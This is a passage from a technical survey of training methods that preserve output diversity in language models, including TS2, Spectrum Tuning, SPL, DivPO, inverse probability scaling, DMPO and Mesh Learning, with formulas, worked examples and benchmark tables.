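The losses above can leave too much probability in the tail. *TS2* (Xu, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can give tokens a probability of exactly zero. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from every logit and sets negative results to zero, with τ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. For logits of 2.0, 1.6, 0.5 and −1.0, τ is 1.3 and sparsemax gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0, while softmax gives 0.51, 0.34, 0.11 and 0.03.

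Sparsemax has its own loss, which stops pushing once the correct token's logit is at least 1 above all the others. If the model then samples with softmax, a close rival can still have up to 37% of the correct token's probability. But so could every token in a vocabulary of 150,000, and together they would swamp the correct one. Xu and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the tail:

$$L = -z_y + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \in S}(z_j^2 - \tau^2) + \tfrac{1}{2} - c \ln \sum_{i \in S \cup \{y\}} P_i$$

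*S* is the set of tokens to which sparsemax gives nonzero probability, *z* are the logits, *y* is the correct token and *P* are the softmax probabilities. The last term moves probability into *S* without favouring any particular token in it.

The penalty partly undoes the early stopping. When *S* contains only the correct token, the last term becomes ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by *c*. Xu and colleagues used *c* = 0.25 for Llama 3.1 8B, so training still narrows the distribution after that point, but more slowly. As expected, variety fell as they raised *c*, and at *c* = 5 it was lower than with cross-entropy.

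They compared the methods after SFT on UltraFeedback. The win rate compares the best of 32 answers, chosen by a reward model, with GPT-4's answers to general requests:

| Model and loss | Win rate | HumanEval, single attempt | HumanEval, at least once in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, cross-entropy | 29.8% | 24.6% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GEM | 31.5% | 31.9% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TS2 | 33.1% | 32.8% | 87.0% |
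| Qwen2 7B, cross-entropy | 31.4% | 44.9% | 86.6% |
| Qwen2 7B, GEM | 33.9% | 41.8% | 90.2% |
| Qwen2 7B, TS2 | 37.5% | 42.2% | 91.5% |

TS2 did best with repeated sampling, though Qwen2 became slightly less reliable on single attempts. Removing the tail penalty raised diversity scores sharply, but the win rate collapsed. When prompted for a single digit, models trained with cross-entropy put nearly all the probability on one digit, while models trained with TS2 spread it over more digits and gave little to irrelevant tokens.

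The paper's evidence that TS2 preserves knowledge is weaker. It rests largely on multiple-choice questions, where a model gets credit if any of up to 32 attempts is correct. With 32 attempts, a model guessing at random among four options would almost always hit the right one, so more varied answers can raise this score whether or not the model knows the answer.

TS2 changes the shape of the distribution by preserving close alternatives and lowering the probability of the tail. The steeper drop should make cutoff rules work better, but the model's own ranking determines where the drop falls. If X ranks above C, any cutoff that keeps C will also keep X.

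### Training on several valid answers

A developer can also keep cross-entropy and give the model more than one answer to learn from. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, used a target distribution *P*\* over a list of valid answers *V*:

$$L = -\sum_{y \in V} P^*(y) \ln P(y)$$

With an even target, the optimum has perfect shape and order calibration. In the five-answer example, A, B and C would each get one third, and X and Y would get zero.

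They trained chat versions of Gemma 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B for at most 50 steps, changing less than 0.1% of the parameters. For random numbers from 1 to 10, Llama 2's entropy rose from 1.07 to 2.29, out of a maximum of 2.30. For baby names, the target was a sample of 200 real names. The number of different names in 1,000 answers rose from 129 to 490, and most answers were names outside the training sample. Stopping early probably helped, since a perfect fit would have produced only those 200 names.

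The effect also carried over to other tasks. The researchers trained Llama 2 on six simple kinds of random choice, such as picking a fruit or a date, and then asked it for 1,000 fictional biographies. The name Evelyn appeared 11 times, down from 284, and the share of people born in 1985 fell from 76% to 21%. But 76% of the characters were still women, down from 97%. Training on 210 balanced combinations of gender, birth year and birthplace brought that share to 49%.

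This method needs a list or sample of valid answers, so Zhang and colleagues say it isn't directly applicable to open-ended writing. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that case by training on many outputs from each of more than 90 tasks with natural variation, including survey answers, poems and random draws. Each training text contains a task description followed by many outputs in random order, and the loss covers only the outputs. The model must predict the first output from the description alone, which encourages it to spread probability over everything that might fit. It can use the earlier outputs to predict the later ones.

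Spectrum Tuning trained base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B for one pass over the data, to avoid memorization. On held-out multiple-choice tasks, the tuned models had a lower loss than their base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. For example, when Gemma predicted individuals' answers to a values survey, the loss was 1.50 for the base model, 4.10 for Google's instruction-tuned version and 1.36 after Spectrum Tuning. Accuracy was between 40% and 43% for all three, so the losses differed mostly because the models spread probability over the options differently.

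Sorensen and colleagues report that on free-text tasks, Spectrum Tuning usually matched the base model and often covered more of the valid outputs than either the base or the instruction-tuned model. It trains the model to match the frequencies in the data, so it produces an even spread only when the data are evenly spread. The training leaves out chat-style data, so these results don't show whether the same model could also be a good general assistant.

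### Changing the loss compared with changing the data

A loss function can't identify valid answers that the data leave out. Suppose A, B and C are valid answers to a prompt and X is not. If the training data contain only A, nothing in them distinguishes B and C from X. GEM protects B, C and X to some degree, and TS2 separates them by the model's existing ranking. If the data also include B and C, even cross-entropy can raise their probabilities above X's.

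Collecting more answers per prompt takes more work, and the extra answers help only if they really differ. Several answers from one narrow model would mostly repeat its most likely ones. Changing the loss is easier because it works with existing datasets. It can also make better use of varied data, since GEM would raise the probability of a rare answer above its frequency in the data, while cross-entropy would only match that frequency.

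This table compares the methods by what their objectives should do to shape and order. None of these studies labelled valid and invalid tokens and compared their ranks, so the entries for order are predictions from the objectives:

| Method | What it changes | Shape | Order | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future-entropy adjustment | Probabilities after training | Can preserve it | Can lower tokens that derail the text | None |
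| Reshaped rewards | Pretraining loss | Sharper or flatter | Not directly | 20B, with 1B active per token |
| GEM | SFT loss | Flatter | Not directly | 70B |
| c-Div | SFT loss | Flatter | Not directly | 8B |
| λ-PR | SFT loss | Flatter | Not directly | 14B |
| TOFU | SFT loss | Flatter | Not directly | 14B |
| TS2 | SFT loss | Keeps close rivals, lowers the tail | Not directly | 8B |
| Even targets | SFT data | Even over listed answers | Raises listed answers | 13B |
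| Spectrum Tuning | SFT data | Matches the data | Raises answers in the data | 14B |

Only GEM has results for models with more than 20 billion parameters, and every model in the table is small compared with the leading commercial ones. Larger models may fit a single example answer faster, which would make the choice of loss more important, or they may generalize better from varied data.

Researchers could compare the two approaches directly by fine-tuning one base model on the same prompts, with either one or several answers per prompt, using both cross-entropy and GEM in each case. They would need to keep total training equal and test each model at several temperatures. They should then apply preference optimization or reinforcement learning, because none of these SFT studies shows whether the added variety survives later stages.

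## Changing preference optimization and reinforcement learning

Variety that survives SFT can still disappear in later stages, because dividing a small difference in reward by a small β produces a large difference in probability. Developers can counter this by changing the penalty, the pairs of answers they train on, or the target distribution.

### Splitting the KL penalty

In Soft Preference Learning (SPL), Slocum and colleagues separate the two effects of the usual KL penalty, giving a weight α to spreading probability and a weight β to staying close to the reference model:

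$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[r(y)\right] + \alpha H(P) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\ln P_{\text{ref}}(y)\right]$$

*H*(*P*) is the entropy over whole answers. Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary objective. The optimum is

$$P_{\text{opt}}(y) \propto P_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred one of two answers, and the reference model gave both equal probability. The optimal odds in favor of the majority answer are then 1.5^(1/α). With α and β both at 0.1, the majority answer gets 98% of the probability. Raising α to 0.2 lowers this to 88%, and raising it to 1 gives 60%, the same as the share of raters who preferred that answer.

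Ordinary RLHF with β = 1 would also give 60% here, but it would tie the model much more closely to the reference than SPL would. If the reference model made the minority answer nine times as likely as the majority answer, RLHF with β = 1 would give the majority answer only 14%, while SPL with α = 1 and β = 0.1 would give it 55%.

To get SPL's optimum, raise the probability of each whole answer under the ordinary optimum to the power β/α, then rescale the results so they sum to 1. The ratio α/β therefore acts as a temperature for whole answers, whereas the usual temperature setting flattens the distribution of one token at a time.

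Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct on human preference data with DPO and with SPL, and compared the nine trade-offs between three measures of variety and three of quality. SPL did better than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine, and better than DPO with any of the usual cutoff rules on six. SPL's answers still lost some quality as they became more varied, but they never became mostly nonsense, even at α/β = 11. Without a cutoff, DPO's answers were nearly always incoherent at temperatures above 1.5.

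They also trained another Mistral 7B model on general preference data and gave it mathematics problems. These are the results on grade-school problems:

| Measure | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems, first attempt | 34.2% | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| Hard problems, first attempt | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Medium problems, at least once in 128 | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
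| Hard problems, at least once in 128 | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |

SPL helped only when the model had many attempts at hard problems, and a slightly larger α removed the gain. On easy problems, SPL lowered first-attempt accuracy by about ten points. When SPL and DPO both used min-p sampling, DPO did best on the hard grade-school problems and SPL did best on the hard problems from a more difficult set, so a good cutoff rule can replace some of SPL's benefit.

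SPL also improved confidence calibration on multiple-choice questions. CATTO, another proposed training objective, targets calibration directly by matching a model's confidence in a token to how often the token is correct. Calibration is a different goal from spreading probability over many valid answers.

### Reversing the KL penalty

Another option is to penalize forward KL instead of reverse KL. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which Wang and colleagues tested several penalties with DPO. Reverse KL gave the best accuracy but the least variety, while forward KL gave the most variety but lower accuracy.

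This trade-off is unsurprising because the reference model assigns probability to mistakes as well as good alternatives. On a mathematics problem with one correct answer, much of the entropy that forward KL preserves may come from wrong answers. Forward KL makes more sense when the reference model's rare answers are mostly good.

### Training on rare good answers

Lanchantin and colleagues keep DPO's loss and change which answers it compares. Their method, Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), builds each training pair in four steps:

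1. The model writes many answers to one prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers whose scores are close to the highest form the chosen pool, and those close to the lowest form the rejected pool. A setting ρ defines "close" as a percentage of the range between the two scores.
3. A diversity measure picks the most unusual answer in the chosen pool and the most typical one in the rejected pool.
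4. DPO trains the model to prefer the first of these to the second.

The simplest diversity measure is the probability the model assigns to an answer, with less likely answers counting as more unusual. The alternatives are the rarity of the answer's words and a judge model's assessment.

In the running example, the graded rewards were 1.00 for A, 0.95 for B, 0.90 for C, 0.50 for X and 0.20 for Y. Standard DPO would pair the best answer, A, with the worst, Y, although A is already much more likely than Y. With ρ at 40%, DivPO's chosen pool is A, B and C, and its rejected pool is X and Y. It pairs C, the least likely good answer, with X, the most likely bad one. C is less likely than X, so this pair directly targets the order fault.

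DivPO should also cause less squeezing than standard DPO, because squeezing is strongest when the penalized answer is already unlikely. But choosing the rarest high-scoring answer can select one that the reward model overrated. If Y were overrated, for example, DivPO would choose it over C because Y is rarer.

Lanchantin and colleagues first tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by asking for random personas, each with a first name, a city and an occupation in a fixed format. They generated 10,000 personas per model and counted the distinct values of each attribute as a share of the valid personas. In the online versions, the model wrote new answers throughout training:

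| Model | Distinct values, average | Valid format | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.1% | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% | 0.142 |
| DivPO | 45.0% | 98.7% | 0.139 |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% | 0.139 |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |

DivPO more than doubled DPO's variety with almost no loss in quality. Its gain over the original model is probably larger than it looks, because fewer than half of the original model's outputs were valid, and values repeat less often in a smaller sample. Online DPO produced much less variety than ordinary DPO, so training on newly generated answers does not by itself preserve variety.

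However, the researchers trained and tested on the same prompt. Every valid persona also had the same reward, so most pairs compared a rare valid persona with a common one. The result therefore mainly concerns the shape of the distribution. The model learned the format from separate pairs of valid and invalid personas.

In the story experiment, the model listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title, and the test titles differed from the training titles. At ρ = 30%, DivPO produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, and its quality score was 6.4% lower. The original Llama model then wrote full stories from these lists. Stories based on DivPO's words had 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's and scored about 2% lower. Much of the variety in the lists therefore did not carry over to the stories' vocabulary, and these counts don't show whether the plots differed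 more.

### Dividing the reward by the probability

Sinha and colleagues divide the reward for each outcome by that outcome's current probability to keep training from favoring common correct answers over rare ones. They call this method inverse probability scaling.

Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and a wrong one 0.1. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and the wrong one gets 0, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.1. In ordinary training, an answer's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. The common answer's logit therefore rises at a rate of 0.06 and the rare one's at 0.03, which widens the gap between them.

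With scaling, the common answer earns 1/0.6, or 1.67, each time it appears, and the rare one earns 1/0.3, or 3.33. Multiplying each reward by how often the answer appears gives 1 in both cases, so the common answer no longer gets a larger push. Each logit then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = r_i - p_i \sum_k r_k$$

The rewards sum to 2, so the common answer's logit changes at a rate of 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2, the rare one's at 1 − 0.3 × 2 = +0.4, and the wrong one's at −0.2. The probabilities of the two correct answers converge to one half each. In general, training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

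The method estimates an outcome's probability as its share of the group of answers that GRPO samples for a prompt, so it needs a rule for when two answers count as the same outcome. If a group consists of 16 different stories, each has an estimated probability of 1/16, and every reward grows by the same factor. GRPO then cancels this change when it rescales the rewards within the group.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of reasoning problems with complete lists of valid answers. They measured the share of those answers that each trained model produced:

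| Training method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

FlowRL is also meant to match probabilities to rewards. The gains in valid support are large, and because the lists are complete, extra errors could not raise the score. But the score does not measure what share of the outputs were valid, so it can't rule out a loss of accuracy. The causal-graph result also comes from the best of 15 combinations of group size and probability floor. The others ranged from 17.6% to 42.2%, which suggests the method needs careful tuning.

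The method preserves different outcomes but not different ways of reaching them. In a grid task with two equally rewarded destinations, the model kept visiting both but used only a few routes to each. Likewise, scaling by the final answer would not preserve different methods of solving a mathematics problem with one correct result.

### Matching a distribution within each group

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, keep GRPO's loss and add a term that compares two distributions over the eight answers sampled for a prompt. The target distribution depends only on the rewards:

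$$p_i = \frac{e^{15 r_i}}{\sum_j e^{15 r_j}}$$

DMPO adds a term to the training objective that measures the average squared difference between two distributions over answers. The first distribution sets targets based on reward. Equally rewarded answers have equal targets, and an answer with a reward 0.1 higher than another's gets a target 4.5 times as large. The second distribution comes from the model's average log-probability per token for each answer, so that long answers don't look unlikely just because they are long. DMPO is presented as a practical approximation to forward KL.

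Averaging log-probabilities over tokens weakens the protection for equally good answers. Suppose two 400-token answers have the same reward, but their average log-probabilities differ by 0.05. The distribution computed from these averages gives them 51% and 49%, close to the equal target, even though the model is about 500 million times as likely to generate one as the other. A reward difference of 0.1, however, requires a gap of 1.5 in average log-probability, or 600 over the whole answer. The added term may therefore do more to favour high-reward answers than to preserve equally good ones.

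The experiments used optimization problems such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. The main score is based on how each solution compares with one from a standard algorithm, and invalid solutions get zero. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, DMPO scored 43.1% on problems presented as images, compared with 38.4% for GRPO, and 43.9% on problems in text, compared with 40.1%. In a separate run on mathematics, DMPO's average accuracy was 44.5%, compared with 42.5% for GRPO, so DMPO did not reduce overall quality in either set of tests.

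The evidence for greater variety is indirect, because Li and colleagues did not count distinct solutions. When each model had 16 attempts per problem, both found valid solutions almost every time, but DMPO's quality score was 58.3% and GRPO's was 51.9%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that DMPO keeps more good solutions available. But a model whose solutions were better but no more varied would also score higher with 16 attempts.

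DMPO had lower entropy than GRPO during training, which the DMPO paper attributes to more confident reasoning. Like the pretraining results of Wu and colleagues, this result shows that higher entropy is not necessary for better performance with repeated attempts.

### Setting a target for viewpoints

On questions where people reasonably disagree, a developer may want to set the mix of viewpoints directly. Dierking and colleagues propose this as a remedy for default collapse. They add a penalty that grows as the model's distribution of viewpoints, *p*, moves away from a chosen target *q*. With β as the ordinary KL coefficient and κ as the weight of the new penalty, the best share for viewpoint *s* is

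$$p_{\text{opt}}(s) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{\,1-w}\, q(s)^{\,w}, \qquad w = \frac{\kappa}{\beta + \kappa}$$

In the example with the 60% majority and β = 0.1, a 60/40 target lowers the majority view's share from 98% to 90% at κ = 0.1 and to 68% at κ = 0.9. Answers that express the same view keep the relative probabilities that RLHF would give them. So if RLHF would always express the minority view with the same argument, this method would repeat that argument more often.

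The practical version, called stance-distribution matching, uses one judge model to find prompts where the viewpoint matters and another to rate the answers. It then combines the ratings across prompts and compares the result with the target. Dierking and colleagues consider a target across prompts more natural because they want each view to appear in the right proportion overall. But such a target doesn't guarantee varied answers to any one prompt. A model could meet a 60/40 target by always taking one side on 60% of the prompts and the other side on the rest.

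They ran a preliminary test in two settings with a version of Llama 3 8B. In each, they rewarded one side of one value dimension and set a target mix for another. The model moved towards the rewarded side on the first dimension and closer to the target on the second. The reward measured which side an answer supported, so the test doesn't establish how the method affects general quality.

### Preserving several ways to solve a problem

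Narrowing can eventually reduce accuracy as well as variety. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) found that long RLVR runs often improved for a while and then suddenly lost accuracy. This happened with GRPO and two related algorithms. Adding either a KL or a Jensen–Shannon penalty to GRPO did not reliably prevent it, although the paper cites other work in which Jensen–Shannon and forward KL penalties preserved variety better.

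They explain it using strategies, defined as groups of solutions that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. In their tests, these groups roughly matched recognizable solution methods. They prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and answer length, training concentrates on one strategy per problem. They also derive the minimum number of strategies needed for a given accuracy, and argue that accuracy collapses when training leaves fewer than that. But the formula for this minimum contains unspecified constants, so it can't be used to predict how many strategies a real model needs. On four-option science questions, accuracy did not collapse in the same way, which they attribute to the small number of possible answers.

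Their remedy, Mesh Learning, has two parts. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro suggests four solution methods for each problem, and the model in training attempts the problem with each one. A penalty then discourages any method from gaining ground on the others:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\text{uniform} \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(z - z_{\text{ref}})\right)$$

For each method, *z* is the average log-probability of its correct solutions under the current model, and *z*_ref is the same average under the model before reinforcement learning. If two methods' averages both rise by 2, the penalty is zero. If only the first rises by 2, the softmax of the increases gives 0.88 and 0.12, and the penalty favours the second method until both averages have risen equally. Because the penalty compares growth, it preserves the starting balance instead of making the methods equally likely, so a method that the model rarely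 used before reinforcement learning can remain rare.

Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% on the 2026 AIME with Mesh Learning and 43.3% with the best standard method, a difference of about four of the 30 problems per attempt. On MATH-500, a larger set, the gain was smaller, from 84.3% to 86.8%. Suggesting solution methods without the penalty brought little or no improvement, so the suggestions alone don't explain the gains.

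With 128 attempts per problem, Mesh Learning's lead on the 2026 AIME grew to 32.6 points. This is better evidence of useful variety than first-attempt accuracy, because repeated attempts help only when they differ. The method did not reduce accuracy in these tests, but it depends on another model to propose genuinely different approaches. A developer would also have to replace the answer checker to use the method for stories.

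### Which methods can correct an order fault

The running example shows how the objectives treat invalid answers. The first three rows use the rewards given above, and in the last three the reward model mistakenly gives X 1.05. All the rows show each objective's optimum, with β = 0.05 for the KL penalty and α = 0.10 and β = 0.05 for SPL:

| Objective | A | B | C | X | Y | Validity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
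| KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| SPL | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| KL penalty, X overrated | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| SPL, X overrated | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Inverse probability scaling, X overrated | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

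When the rewards are accurate, every objective ranks the valid answers above the invalid ones. SPL keeps the ranking of the ordinary optimum and only flattens the distribution, so a larger α cannot fix a wrong ranking that the reward failed to correct. Inverse probability scaling ranks answers by reward alone. With a checker that gives invalid answers a reward of zero, it would give A, B and C a probability of one third each and correct both faults. With graded rewards, partial credit for invalid answers lowers validity below the reference model's 0.90.

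SPL preserves the ranking of whole answers but can change the ranking of tokens. Suppose a model asked for a US state gives "Texas" a probability of 0.25 and each of the four states beginning with "New" 0.05. As a first token, "Texas" outranks "New" by 0.25 to 0.20. At α/β = 2, SPL takes the square root of each answer's probability before rescaling, which gives 0.50 for "Texas" and a total of 0.89 for "New", so "New" now outranks "Texas". The transformation moves the distribution towards shape calibration.

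The same arithmetic can promote an invalid token that leads to many different garbled texts. If 10,000 such texts split a probability of 1% equally, their square roots add up to 10, far more than the total for "New". SPL's answers stayed fairly coherent in the experiments, probably because limited training on pairs of real answers doesn't reach this optimum.

The other methods can only partly correct the order of valid and invalid answers. DivPO can train directly on a misordered pair, but only if the model has sampled both answers and the reward model scores them correctly. DMPO and Mesh Learning also depend on sampled answers, so all three methods are as unlikely as GRPO to reach a very low-ranked valid token such as "Darth". Stance-distribution matching multiplies the probability of every answer within a viewpoint by the same factor, so an invalid answer that outranks a valid one with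 the same viewpoint stays ahead.

None of these studies labelled next tokens as valid or invalid and compared their ranks before and after training. Slocum and colleagues came closest with multiple-choice questions, which a model gets right if it ranks the correct letter above the three wrong ones. Models with α/β slightly above 1 were more accurate than the DPO model, so their flatter distributions did not make the top choice wrong more often. But each question had only one valid letter, so the test can't show whether a second or third valid token would rank above the invalid ones.
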